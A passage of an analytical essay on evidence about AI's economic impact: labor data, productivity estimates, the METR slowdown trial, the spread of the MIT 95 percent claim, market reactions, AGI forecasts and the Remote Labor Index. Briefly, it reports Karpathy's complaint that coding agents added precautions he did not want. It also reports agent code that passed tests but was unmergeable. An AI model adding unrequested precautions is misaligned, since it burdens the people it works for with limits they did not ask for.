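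The gap is much smaller in national data. Between 2022 and 2024, it was 13 points in the ADP records but only 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, with an interval that includes zero. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services and disagree mostly on education, health and public administration, where the survey shows young people's employment growing faster in exposed jobs. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights the survey may explain part of the difference. ADP also has few very small firms as clients, so young people who now work for start-ups could be missing from its records. The 19 percent figure is therefore a poor estimate of any effect on the whole country.

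Denmark has had a similar fall in early-career employment in several exposed occupations, and Humlum and Vestergaard could check which employers were behind it. Workplaces that encouraged chatbot use did not cut their share of young workers any more than other workplaces did. Across all workplaces in these occupations, the young workers' share fell by about 0.6 percentage points from a base of about 8 percent. The confidence interval allows a fall of at most 0.33 points due to chatbots at workplaces that encouraged them, and about 43 percent of workplaces did. The most that chatbots could explain is therefore

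0.43 × 0.33 ≈ 0.14 percentage points

or less than a quarter of the fall. This is a serious difficulty for the view that AI was replacing young workers by the end of 2024. The American data run 18 months longer, but that doesn't remove the difficulty, because most of the American gap had also opened by then. One way to reconcile the two is that firms stopped hiring because they expected AI to do the work later, whether or not they had adopted it. That would make AI a cause of the fall without any worker having been replaced by it. In the American data, the fall was steepest in the states with the most AI use, which fits replacement better, but those states differ from the others in many other ways.

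### How a real gain can stay out of the statistics

If everyone in the 11 Danish occupations saved 3 percent of their time and turned all of it into extra output, national output per hour would rise by about 0.6 percent (0.20 × 3 percent), because these occupations account for about a fifth of all hours and earnings. Spread over two years, that is about 0.3 percentage points a year, which normal variation in productivity growth could easily hide.

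Some of the gain would never appear in the national figures. The usual American measure covers only nonfarm businesses, so it leaves out any time that public school teachers save on lesson planning. It also doesn't count an easier working day, or a better-written report sold at the same price.

Two well-known arguments about AI and national productivity start from these problems. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects the gain to be small because AI affects few tasks and saves only a moderate amount on each. Erik Brynjolfsson, who co-wrote the payroll study, thinks official figures understate large gains at first and overstate them later. According to Fortune, the two have been arguing in public for months.

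### Acemoglu's multiplication

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2025), Acemoglu estimates the effect of AI on total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labor and capital combined:

gain in productivity = share of tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

He starts from an estimate that about 20 percent of tasks, weighted by their economic value, are exposed to AI. He assumes that firms will find it worthwhile to use AI for about 23 percent of these within ten years, which leaves 4.6 percent of all tasks. Experiments with chatbots suggest an average saving of 27 percent on labor costs. Since labor makes up only a little over half of the cost of a task, the saving on the task's total cost is about 14.4 percent.

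0.046 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066

Acemoglu estimates that AI would make productivity 0.66 percent higher after ten years, a gain of less than 0.07 percentage points a year. He suspects that even this is too high, because the experiments behind the estimate used tasks that AI can learn easily.

The multiplication seems sound, but the result depends on its inputs. The 23 percent comes from research on computer vision, a different kind of AI, and the 27 percent from experiments with early chatbots. If AI could do twice as many tasks and save twice as much on each, the gain would be four times as large, about 2.6 percent over ten years. The calculation also counts only cost savings on existing tasks, so gains from new products or faster scientific research would be additional.

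### The J-curve

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) argue in *The Productivity J-Curve* that a technology with many uses brings gains only after firms have retrained staff, redesigned procedures and put their data in order. This work uses up paid hours, but the national accounts mostly don't count its result as output, so productivity looks worse than it is. Later the firms produce more, and because the accounts left out most of the earlier investment, productivity seems to grow faster than it does. On a chart, measured productivity dips and then climbs, like a J.

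A hypothetical firm has 100 workers who produce 100 units a year. In its first year using AI, ten of them spend all their time redesigning the firm's procedures, and the other 90 produce 90 units. Measured productivity falls by 10 percent, although the new procedures are worth about ten units. The next year, all 100 workers use the new procedures and produce 108 units. Measured productivity rises by 20 percent (108 ÷ 90), but true output, which includes the value of the redesign work, grows by only 8 percent, from 100 to 108.

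The effect can be large. For computer hardware and software, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimate that productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9 percent higher than the official figures showed. Humlum and Vestergaard think Danish workplaces may be in the early dip, because employers are paying for training and supervision of AI without any visible change in pay or hours.

That reading is possible, but Acemoglu's calculation also predicts a lack of visible results. And if the reorganization turns out badly, the dip is just a loss. The two arguments differ mainly in their predictions for later years. If Acemoglu is right, AI will make no noticeable difference to national productivity in the next ten years, whereas productivity growth should eventually rise well above its old rate if the J-curve applies and the investments work. The J-curve is much harder to test because it has no fixed length,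 so a few more flat years wouldn't refute it.

### American productivity since 2019

Measured productivity in the United States is rising. Output per hour in nonfarm businesses grew at an annualized rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Output grew at an annualized rate of 3.7 percent and hours at 0.1 percent. Productivity rose about 0.9 percent within the quarter and was up 2.1 percent from a year earlier.

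| Period | Productivity growth per year |
|---|---|
| 2007 to 2019 | 1.5% |
| End of 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.2% |
| Third quarter of 2025 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.1% |

Productivity growth since 2019 has been 0.7 percentage points a year faster than before, ten times the effect that Acemoglu expects from AI, though about three of those seven years came before ChatGPT. Growth picked up in early 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release, and Batten's *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell* puts it at 2.7 percent a year from then until the third quarter of 2025. But in September 2023, fewer than 4 percent of American firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI to produce goods or services, far too few to have changed the national figure within months.

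Single quarters are even less informative because, as Haver Analytics' *Revised Productivity* warned, the figures often swing widely. The Standard's *US third quarter productivity rises at fastest pace in two years* reported that productivity grew at an annualized 4.9 percent in the third quarter of 2025 but was only 1.9 percent higher than a year before.

Revisions are another difficulty. In March 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics found that people had worked fewer hours in 2024 and 2025 than it had thought, and raised its estimate of productivity growth since 2019 from 2.0 to 2.2 percent a year. That correction is about three times the annual effect Acemoglu estimates. The newest productivity figure, 3.6 percent, will probably change too, because it came out before the government revised its estimate of economic growth for the third quarter of 2026. On November 25, the government raised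 that estimate from 3.4 to 4.3 percent, according to RTTNews' *U.S. GDP Surges Much More Than Previously Estimated In Q3* (2026).

When economists connect these figures with AI, they often mean spending on AI rather than its use. ColoradoBiz reported in January 2026 that economists saw AI investment raising output while hiring slowed. Building a data center adds to output even if nobody ever works faster because of it. Such investment can therefore raise measured productivity before AI has made any office more efficient, and it could hide a J-curve dip elsewhere in the economy. To credit AI use with the faster growth, economists would need to see that growth concentrated in the industries and firms that use AI most. In Yotzov and colleagues' survey, nearly nine in ten executives had noticed no effect of AI on productivity at their own firm.

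## How markets, press and forecasters responded

Government statisticians publish productivity figures weeks after a quarter ends and often revise them. In the summer of 2025, people who wanted to know sooner whether AI was producing gains had two simpler numbers, METR's 19 percent and the MIT report's 95 percent. Journalists and commentators soon applied both to far more people and tools than the researchers had studied, and many cited the MIT figure as a cause of a fall in technology shares.

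### From 16 maintainers to all programmers

METR published its trial on July 10. The same day, Reuters' *AI slows down some experienced software developers, study finds* (2025) gave the result's main limits in its headline and first sentence, which explained that the developers were working on code they knew. A longer version of the text, quoted in Slashdot's *AI Slows Down Some Experienced Software Developers, Study Finds* (2025), added that the researchers did not expect a slowdown among junior engineers or in unfamiliar code.

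Other headlines dropped these limits. Allwork.Space's *AI Tools Backfire, Dramatically Slowing Down Senior Programmers, New Study Finds* (2025) reprints the Reuters text but omits "some" from the title. The next day, the technology site The Register also left "experienced" out of its headline. A blogger at Bucknell University reused that headline for a post, *AI coding tools make developers slower but they think they're faster*, and wanted the paper to reach the chief executives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and every other company hoping to replace workers with AI.

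The blogger described the trial correctly, including the 16 experienced developers, but misapplied the result. A company that wants to cut staff might use AI to write new software or to help junior programmers work on code they have never seen, and METR's trial didn't cover either use.

METR's summary introduced the participants as experienced developers working on their own projects, but its next sentence, which Willison quoted on July 12, was that "when developers use AI tools, they take 19% longer than without". On its own, that sentence reads as a claim about developers in general. A Fortune subheading was broader still, referring to workers rather than developers ("Why AI is slowing some workers down"), though the article itself was about the programmers.

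### August 15 to 20

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, and an article excerpted in Briefly's *Suddenly, Silicon Valley Is Lowering AI Expectations* called the launch a "rocky rollout". A week later, OpenAI chief Sam Altman told reporters over dinner that investors as a whole were overexcited about AI, and compared the AI boom to the dotcom bubble of the 1990s. The Verge published his remarks on August 15, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Chief Sam Altman Cautions Against AI Bubble*. He also called AI the most important thing to happen in a very long time and said he expected OpenAI to spend trillions of dollars on data centers.

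Fortune published Estrada's article on the MIT report at 6:54 a.m. New York time on August 18. The same day, Citron Research, a firm that bets on falling share prices, attacked the software company Palantir in *OpenAI at $500B Puts Palantir at $40* (2025).

Technology shares fell on Tuesday, August 19. The figures below come from Nusca (2025), *Just don’t call it an AI bubble*, and Tairov, *The Nasdaq 100 has one of its worst one-day drops since April*. The Oracle news comes from Smith (2025), *AI anxiety has sent markets into a tizzy*.

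| Index or company | Change on August 19 | Other news |
|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq Composite | −1.4% | |
| S&P 500 | −0.6% | |
| Dow Jones | 0.0% | |
| Palantir | −9.4% | Citron's report |
| Oracle | −5.9% | Layoffs in its cloud division |
| AMD | −5.4% | |
| Arm | −5% | |
| Nvidia | −3.5% | Results due the following week |
| Home Depot | +3.1% | Good quarterly results |
| Intel | +7% | Investment by SoftBank, possible government stake |

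Nvidia made up about 8 percent of the S&P 500, according to Michigan Public (2025). Its 3.5 percent fall therefore took about 0.28 percentage points off the index, nearly half of the day's loss.

Selling continued on Wednesday morning, when Palantir fell as much as 9.8 percent, but stocks soon recovered most of that day's losses. Palantir closed down 1.1 percent and Nvidia 0.1 percent, according to Value the Markets' copy of the Associated Press's closing report, *Wall Street steadies after Nvidia, Palantir and other AI stars trim their losses*.

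### Did the MIT report cause the fall?

Wiblin calls the 95 percent claim a myth "that moved global markets". The evidence that it moved markets comes mostly from what a few people told reporters. An unnamed trader close to a large technology fund told the Financial Times that the story was "spooking people", according to PYMNTS's *AI Bubble Worries ‘Spooking’ Tech Investors*. The head of equities at UBS Global Wealth Management thought the report was one possible contributor to the sell-off, according to Choe (2025) in *More drops for Nvidia, Palantir and other AI stars drag Wall Street*. Nolan (2025) wrote in *U.S. tech stocks slide after Altman warns of ‘bubble’ in AI* that the sell-off "appeared to be sparked in part" by the report.

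The timing of Estrada's article and Altman's remarks only loosely matches Tuesday's fall. The article came out more than two hours before the American markets opened on Monday, so investors had a full day to react before the fall. Altman's remarks had been public for even longer. A story can take a day to spread, but the delay means the fall may have had other causes.

Prices had also started to slip before Estrada's article. The S&P 500 was heading for its fourth straight loss on Wednesday, so the first came on Friday. Palantir's decline began earlier still. Lichtenberg (2025) reported in *How AI darling Palantir became the S&P 500’s best and worst stock* that it lost more than 17 percent over six straight sessions. If the last of these was August 20, Palantir lost about 7 percent in the four sessions before the big fall, three of them before the article appeared.

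Citron's criticism better explains the fall in Palantir's shares. Its founder, Andrew Left, had argued on television the week before that the shares would only start to look cheap at $40. Citron reached this price in its written report by comparing Palantir with OpenAI, which was about to be valued at $500 billion, or roughly 17 times its expected 2026 revenue. At the same multiple, Palantir's expected revenue of $5.6 billion would make the company worth about $95 billion, or $40 for each of its 2.37 billion shares. This argument doesn't depend on whether the companies in the MIT report succeeded with AI, but it also doesn't explain why AMD and Arm fell by 5 percent or more.

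High valuations are a more general explanation. The Nasdaq had risen more than 40 percent since April, and an investment director quoted by Tairov considered a pause normal after such a rise. In its closing report on August 20, the Associated Press suggested that the larger factor might be that the shares had become too expensive. However, they had been expensive for weeks, so this explains why a small trigger could cause a fall but not why the fall came that Tuesday. Investors may also have wanted to take some profits before a speech on Friday by Jerome Powell, the chair of the Federal Reserve.

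Most of these explanations are compatible. The MIT report and Altman's remarks could both have persuaded nervous owners of expensive shares to sell, and the flat Dow suggests the worry was mostly about technology. But the same pattern would appear whichever piece of bad news about AI the sellers were reacting to, or if they were only taking profits on the shares that had gained most. The report probably contributed to the fall, but nobody can say how much.

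The fall was also fairly ordinary. It was the Nasdaq's biggest one-day drop since August 1, less than three weeks earlier, according to the Financial Times text quoted in Slashdot's *US Tech Stocks Hit By Concerns Over Future of AI Boom*. Fortune (2025) reported that the Nasdaq 100, an index of large companies on the same exchange, lost only 0.16 percent over August. Nvidia dropped another 3.3 percent on the last trading day of the month, but Deutsche Bank's analysts attributed that to a weak forecast from the chipmaker Marvell and news from China's Alibaba.

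### Investors who wanted a reason to sell

Jeremy Kahn, Fortune's AI editor, thought the reaction had more to do with investors than with AI. In *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors* (Kahn, 2025), he argued that they were "actively looking for reasons to bail". Altman had been talking about privately held start-ups, but traders applied his remarks to public companies. They also misread the MIT report as a judgment of all AI.

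Kahn's best evidence is a comparison with earlier surveys. The consulting firm Capgemini found in 2023 that 88 percent of AI pilots never reached production, and S&P Global found in 2025 that companies had abandoned 42 percent of their generative AI pilots. Neither result hurt the stock market. Investors' mood may well explain why similar news later seemed to lower prices.

The comparison isn't perfect, because the earlier surveys didn't carry MIT's name and weren't about returns. "Zero return" suggests that even finished tools are worthless, which is a worse result than a pilot failing to reach production. Kahn's argument is also hard to test, because people don't look for a cause when the market doesn't fall. Even so, it fits the sequence of events better than the idea that one report surprised a confident market.

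### From custom tools to all AI

This table shows how the 95 percent claim, which began with a chart about task-specific tools, became a claim about all corporate AI as people repeated it.

| Date in 2025 | Where | What the 95 percent is a share of |
|---|---|---|
| July | The MIT report's chart | Organizations, most of which never tried a task-specific tool |
| July | The MIT report's summary | Organizations with "zero return" from generative AI |
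| August 18 | Estrada | Generative AI pilots at companies |
| August 20 | Nolan | Companies that invest in generative AI |
| November 11 | Walch | All AI initiatives at companies |

*Why your AI projects keep failing* (Walch, 2025), a Fortune commentary by an official of the Project Management Institute, said that 95 percent of "enterprise AI initiatives" were failing to deliver a measurable profit-and-loss impact. That category would include a bank's fraud detection software or a factory's system for predicting when machines will break down. Companies had used much of this technology for years before ChatGPT, and the 5 percent figure in the MIT report's chart did not cover it.

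The report had already gone from the chart to "zero return", so each later writer needed to change only a word or two. Smith and Kahn also both repeated Estrada's inflated numbers of interviews and survey responses. According to a note on Smith's article, Fortune used generative AI for the first draft and an editor checked the facts. Kahn's article has the same error but no such note, so AI drafting can't explain the error.

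Paul Roetzer, who runs a company that teaches marketers about AI, thinks the claim that 95% of AI pilots fail spread because people who already believed in a bubble took it as proof. In Marketing AI Institute's *That Viral MIT Study Claiming 95% of AI Pilots Fail*, he advised people to spend three minutes reading a study's methodology before sharing it. Hardly anyone could get hold of the report in the first days, which made this difficult.

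The claim was also useful to people who sell AI. Five of the ten outside commentators in Smith's article worked for companies with AI products. One of them, the head of the search software company Lucidworks, called the 95 percent figure alarming and blamed it on customers, citing his own research that 65 percent of teams were introducing AI without the necessary technical foundations. Vendors can accept the failure rate and offer to fix the problem, so they have little reason to check whether the figure is true. METR's finding of a slowdown was less convenient for sellers of coding tools, and it met more resistance from people who used those tools.

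### Arguments from experience

One of these users was the developer Les Orchard, who saw many people greet METR's result with "I told you so". He had just spent a month programming with AI and wrote that the result directly contradicted his experience, though he allowed that he might have "drunk too much Kool-Aid". METR's participants had also felt faster, so his impression alone couldn't show whether AI had sped him up.

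Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who later led AI development at Tesla, drew the opposite conclusion from his own use of the tools. In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he argued that agents still lacked too many abilities to work like an employee, such as learning something on the job and remembering it later. He had just written nanochat, a small program for training a chatbot, and had found coding agents of little help. They kept misunderstanding unconventional code and added precautions he didn't want.

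METR's participants and the managers interviewed for the MIT report had complaints similar to Karpathy's, but he didn't need either study to support his, because a good programmer can see in the code what the agents did wrong. Orchard, however, was judging how much time he had saved, and METR had shown that good programmers can get that badly wrong.

Karpathy's inference from those faults to a ten-year wait is much weaker. He based the estimate on his general sense, after many years in the field, of how long such problems take to solve. In January 2026, he wrote that agents had gone from writing about a fifth of his code in November to most of it in December. That doesn't refute his estimate for AGI, but it shows how quickly a judgment based on current tools can become outdated.

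### What moved the forecasts

Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, has a long-running question about when the first "weakly general AI" will appear. After the summer of 2025, the median answer moved to a later date.

| Date of the forecast | Median date | Time still to wait |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | April 2027 | 20 months |
| November 2025 | November 2027 | 24 months |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | 25 months |

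The median date moved 16 months later, but 11 months passed between the first forecast and the last. A forecaster who always thinks the event is two years away has to move the date one month later every month. The expected wait therefore grew by only five months, four of them between August and November 2025.

The forecasts don't include reasons, so it is unclear whether the productivity studies contributed to that change. The first forecast dates from August, after METR had published its trial, so it may already include any effect the trial had. Investors' worries about a bubble, disappointment over GPT-5 and Karpathy's interview could all have influenced the next one.

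The question has little to do with work. To count as weakly general, a single system must pass a version of the Turing test, do well on language puzzles and school mathematics, and learn to play an old video game. A forecaster who learned that AI had slowed down 16 open-source maintainers would have no direct reason to change the date. Disappointment with GPT-5 is a more likely cause, because a new flagship model is direct evidence of how fast these abilities are improving. Some forecasters may also have doubted that anyone would bother to run all of these tests on one system, which could help explain why the expected wait did not get shorter in 2026, even though models improved a great deal.

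In November 2025, Kokotajlo, of the AI 2027 group, wrote on X that things seemed to be going somewhat slower than in the AI 2027 scenario, and that he now told people to expect AGI around 2030, with a lot of uncertainty. In December, the group released a new forecasting model that put the full automation of coding roughly three years later than its April model had, mainly because the group now expected AI to speed up AI research less in the years before that point.

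METR's trial is relevant to that expectation because programmers who lose time with AI are not speeding up research. But the trial was one of several pieces of evidence, and a forecaster could also expect less early speedup because experiments take time to run. The MIT report was even less relevant to these forecasts, since whether an insurance company profits from a contract analysis tool makes little difference to how fast an AI laboratory can improve its models.

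In April 2026, the group moved its forecast part of the way back towards its earlier dates. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) puts the doubling time of METR's time horizon at 4 to 4.5 months, close to the four months the group had noted when it published AI 2027 a year before. The evidence was again about what models could do on test tasks, and it came from METR, which had also run the trial that gave sceptics their best figure the previous summer.

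## Whether the evidence counts against imminent transformative AI

Many people took the disappointing results of 2025 as a reason to doubt that AI would soon transform the economy. Written out in full, their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. If transformative AI were only a few years away, today's systems would already bring large gains at work.
2. Today's systems do not bring large gains at work.
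3. So transformative AI is more than a few years away.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one of them.

Whether large gains are missing depends on the date and the kind of work. AI slowed down the maintainers in METR's early 2025 study, and nearly nine in ten executives reported no effect on their firm's productivity. But He and colleagues estimated that by April 2026 AI had raised developers' output at one company to 1.46 times its earlier level. That gain is large for a new tool but modest for the start of an industrial revolution. Most of the disagreement is about the other premise, that large gains would have to come early.

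### Two views of a slow start

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make the best case that a slow start points to a slow transformation. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect its effects to be large but to take decades. After someone invents a better AI method, someone still has to turn it into a useful product, and people and organizations have to change how they work. Factory owners needed decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because they had to rearrange whole factories around them.

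Narayanan and Kapoor also think test scores make AI look readier for use than it is. A model can pass the bar exam, but lawyers' daily work is different from answering exam questions. Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous. Their example is a hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In actual use, the tool missed two thirds of the cases.

The productivity results of 2025 fit this view well, but the view doesn't depend on them. If METR had found that AI saved the maintainers 20 percent of their time, Narayanan and Kapoor could still have expected the transformation to take decades.

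AI 2027 predicts that the large gains will start inside an AI company that is automating its own research. AI systems would then help to fix today's weaknesses, such as the inability to learn on the job, so these needn't cause decades of delay. Flat national productivity a year before the superhuman coder arrives would fit this scenario. METR's trial is somewhat stronger evidence against it, because the scenario implies that good programmers should benefit early, but the trial didn't cover programmers at AI companies.

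Members of the two groups published a joint essay in November 2025, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until far more capable systems exist, and that such systems would not be normal if they arrived soon. They mainly disagree about how soon such systems will arrive, and one year's productivity figures are weak evidence on that question.

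### What one slowdown does to a forecast

The premise that large gains must come early is too strong, because it rules out a slowdown if transformative AI is near. A more plausible premise is that a slowdown is less likely if transformative AI is near than if it is not. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, then shows how far a forecast should move.

P(near | slowdown) = P(slowdown | near) × P(near) ÷ P(slowdown)

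The following numbers are only illustrative. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 percent chance that transformative AI is near. They would give a result like METR's a probability of 0.3 if it is near and 0.5 if it is not:

(0.3 × 0.2) ÷ (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.06 ÷ 0.46 ≈ 0.13

The forecast falls from 20 to about 13 percent. That is a real change, but it doesn't settle the matter.

The result depends on the ratio between the probability of a slowdown if transformative AI is imminent (0.3) and the probability if it is not (0.5). If the two probabilities are equal, the estimate stays at 20 percent. If they are 0.1 and 0.5, it falls to about 5 percent. That ratio is probably too extreme, because METR deliberately studied experts on mature projects, whom even a very useful tool might not have helped.

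The MIT report's 95 percent figure should change the forecast much less. Most of the organizations counted in that figure had never tried a task-specific tool, which could easily have been true in mid-2025 whether or not transformative AI was near.

Some people expected transformative AI soon partly because programmers said AI had made them much faster. METR's trial showed that such reports can be wrong even about the direction of the effect, so anyone who had relied on them should have lowered their forecast for that reason too.

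### Why time horizons rose while programmers slowed down

METR reported fast-growing time horizons in March 2025 and the slowdown in July. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the two models the programmers mainly used, had a time horizon of about an hour. Many of their tasks took about that long, so one would expect the model to be some help.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes a test of why it wasn't. METR took 18 tasks from two of the trial's projects, 15 from stdlib and three from Hypothesis, a tool for testing Python programs. The original maintainers had averaged 1.3 hours per task. METR had an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet do the tasks alone, then ran the tests the maintainers had written for their own solutions. The agent couldn't see those tests.

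The model's code passed all the tests in 38 percent of attempts, with a confidence interval of plus or minus 19 points. That is about the rate to expect from a model that completes half of all one-hour tasks, so these tasks were apparently no harder than those used to measure the time horizon, at least under automated grading.

METR's staff then read 15 of the agent's submissions and judged that a maintainer could not merge any of them into the project without substantial further work.

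| Problem | Submissions that passed the tests (4) | Submissions that failed the tests (11) |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 25% | 100% |
| Too few tests of its own | 100% | 91% |
| Poor or missing documentation | 75% | 89% |
| Formatting errors | 75% | 73% |
| Other poor code quality | 50% | 64% |

The automatic tests check little beyond the first row. Maintainers also care about the other four rows, because strangers will have to understand and change the code years later. A model's time horizon can therefore grow while its code remains unusable in a project like stdlib. METR suspects that training contributes to the problem, since companies often train models on tasks that a computer can grade.

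Fifteen submissions is a very small sample. Even if 18 percent of the agent's submissions were usable in general, a sample of 15 would contain no usable code about one time in 20. METR also used a basic agent, and many software projects have lower standards than the two in this study.

The comparison explains why a good test score didn't mean finished work, but it doesn't fully explain the slowdown. METR estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to make one of the agent's submissions usable, or 26 minutes if it had passed the tests. The work usually takes 78 minutes, so a maintainer who started from the agent's code would seem to save 36. However, METR's staff could compare the code with the maintainer's finished solution, so they already knew what was wrong. A maintainer has to write the prompt, wait for the answer and find the faults. People in the trial also often threw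 the AI's code away and started again.

Usefulness can also rise suddenly when work has to meet several standards at once. Suppose code has to meet five independent requirements. If a model meets each one half the time, only 3 percent of its code is usable (0.5⁵). If it meets each one 80 percent of the time, 33 percent is usable, and at 95 percent, 77 percent is. A maintainer would see almost no benefit for a long time and then quickly see a large one, even though the model had improved steadily.

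### Freelance projects judged by people

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI built a benchmark that relies on human judges throughout. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025) describes its 240 projects, most of them bought from freelancers on the platform Upwork. They include architectural plans, animated advertisements, product designs and data analysis. The freelancers took 29 hours per project on average (median 11.5), and the median price was $200.

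An agent gets the client's instructions and files. Trained judges compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the freelancer's.

In October 2025, the best agent on the index reached 2.5 percent. This was in some ways better evidence for the sceptical argument than METR's trial, because the index covers far more kinds of work and nobody can blame the result on programmers who hadn't learned to use their tools. The index also came from a group that warns of AI's dangers and had no obvious reason to make AI look weak.

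Human judges turned out to be essential. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that by July 2026, researchers had built an automated judge and adjusted it to agree with people about older models. For two newer models, the automated judge gave success rates of 17.9 and 18.8 percent, while people had found 6.3 and 8.3 percent. One of these models, GPT-5.5, had used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but its actual 3D model was malformed, which a judge could notice only by opening the 3D file.

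The center also couldn't describe the results with a time horizon, because the models did no worse on projects that had taken people longer. They failed at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, and finished some long ones in minutes. A time horizon of 16 hours on software tasks therefore doesn't mean that a model can do two days of work in any office job.

### A single measurement and a trend

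These 2025 figures all measure how good AI was at one moment. Whether transformative AI is near also depends on how fast AI improves, which a single measurement can't show. Becker and colleagues wrote in their trial paper that the agents' partial successes were immense progress compared with one or two years earlier, and that AI might soon speed up even these maintainers if that pace continued.

The best automation rate on the Remote Labor Index reached 15.8 percent in July 2026. On November 10, it was 41.3 percent, according to Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), up from 2.5 percent about a year earlier. The 2.5 percent rate was therefore not a reliable sign that this kind of work would be safe for decades.

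Part of the rise came from a better setup for the models. By July, each agent had a full desktop with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that criticized its work. But scores also vary widely among the newest models. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3 percent, while second-place Claude Opus 5.5 reached 21.3 percent.

METR's time horizon rose quickly too, from about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which METR evaluated in March 2026. METR says its tasks can't reliably measure longer horizons. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on METR's January 2026 update, puts the growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and treats this as a sign that AGI could be about three years away. It also predicts slower growth from 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewarded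 attempts, uses a sizable share of computing budgets.

A sceptic can reply that a trend on test tasks need not continue, or carry over to work. The Remote Labor Index partly answers this, since people judge the results by a client's standards. But it leaves out conversations with clients, physical work and projects that run for months, so a score of 41 percent does not mean that AI can do 41 percent of remote work. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reviews the index and two similar benchmarks. Brand and Burnham expect higher scores to go with more useful AI, but consider the tasks too self-contained for a high score to mean that AI can do a whole job.

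The research group Epoch AI has some direct evidence of that limit. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that Epoch gave six models tasks from its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee, not even the two with the highest scores on its index of AI capabilities. The gap between benchmark scores and usable work therefore persisted beyond the models of 2025, even though AI could do far more paid work than a year before.

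### Slow adoption

People on both sides accept that diffusion lags behind capability. If firms need years to reorganize, both the small effects that executives reported in 2025 and the flat or falling measured productivity at the start of a J-curve are compatible with very capable AI.

This objection works against the surveys of firms but not against METR's trial. Its participants were already using the tools when they lost time.

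Narayanan and Kapoor instead see slow diffusion as the main reason to expect a slow transformation, however good the models become. An AI system that could do most office jobs would not yet be transformative if hospitals, courts and insurers took 20 years to allow its use. But they can't also treat small productivity gains as strong evidence that AI is weak, because their theory predicts small gains at first even from a capable technology.

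The length of the lag is uncertain. Factory owners had to rebuild their factories to use electric motors, whereas a company can switch to a better AI model in an afternoon, although the company still has to decide who checks the work and who is responsible for mistakes. An AI system that could learn a job as a new employee does would need less reorganization, but nobody has yet demonstrated one.

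Spending suggests that adoption is already fast by historical standards. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In early 2026, it was growing at an annualized rate of 8-fold. He thinks customers usually get more value than they pay for because cheap open models keep prices down. Even so, revenue is better evidence of how fast AI is spreading than of how much it helps.

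### Helping people and replacing them

METR's trial measured how much AI helped a person who stayed in charge. Forecasts of transformative AI are mostly about systems that do the work on their own, and that ability can improve at a very different rate from AI's usefulness as an assistant.

Suppose a task takes 60 minutes by hand. A programmer first gives it to an AI agent, which takes 20 minutes of instructions and checking. If the agent's work is no good, the programmer does the task by hand after all. With a success rate of *p*, the average time is

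20 + (1 − *p*) × 60 minutes

At a success rate of 25 percent, the programmer needs 65 minutes and loses time. The programmer needs 50 minutes at a success rate of 50 percent and 26 minutes at 90 percent. If the agent becomes so reliable that nobody needs to instruct or check it, the programmer's time falls to zero. A small loss today could therefore become a very large gain after a moderate improvement in reliability.

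The reply is that the last step may be the hardest, because someone has to notice when the agent fails. In a hospital or a bank, that person has to keep checking even when failures become rare. Narayanan and Kapoor expect supervising AI to become a large part of many jobs. The 2025 evidence was also weaker for AI replacing workers than for AI helping them. Agents working alone finished 2.5 percent of freelance projects, while a quarter of METR's participants seem to have saved time.

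By late 2026, there were signs that agents were affecting hiring. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Tsyvinski, 2026) combines 34.8 million American job postings with records of token use on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to more than 400 AI models. It measures a company's exposure to agents by how closely its share price moves with weekly agent use. A company with one standard deviation more exposure had 2.1 percent lower growth in job postings over the next six months, with the difference concentrated in junior jobs. Exposure to AI use in general made no clear difference after controlling for exposure to agents.

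This result would be expected if agents replace some work while chatbots mainly help with it. But the exposure measure is based on investors' reactions, not on what companies do with AI. Investors may favor companies that are about to cut costs anyway, and a company can post fewer jobs because it hopes agents will do the work later. A 2 percent change is also far from a transformed labor market.

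### Gains inside a few laboratories

The AI 2027 scenario requires one or a few companies to automate AI research, so the most relevant evidence is about programmers and researchers at those companies. Until 2026, nearly all of that evidence came from the companies themselves.

| Figure for Anthropic | Who produced it |
|---|---|
| Claude wrote over 80% of merged code in May 2026 | Anthropic (self-reported) |
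| Claude "led" 26% of AI research work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February | Anthropic (self-reported, rated by its own models) |
| Staff about 12 times as productive with the newest internal model | Staff, in informal polls (self-reported) |
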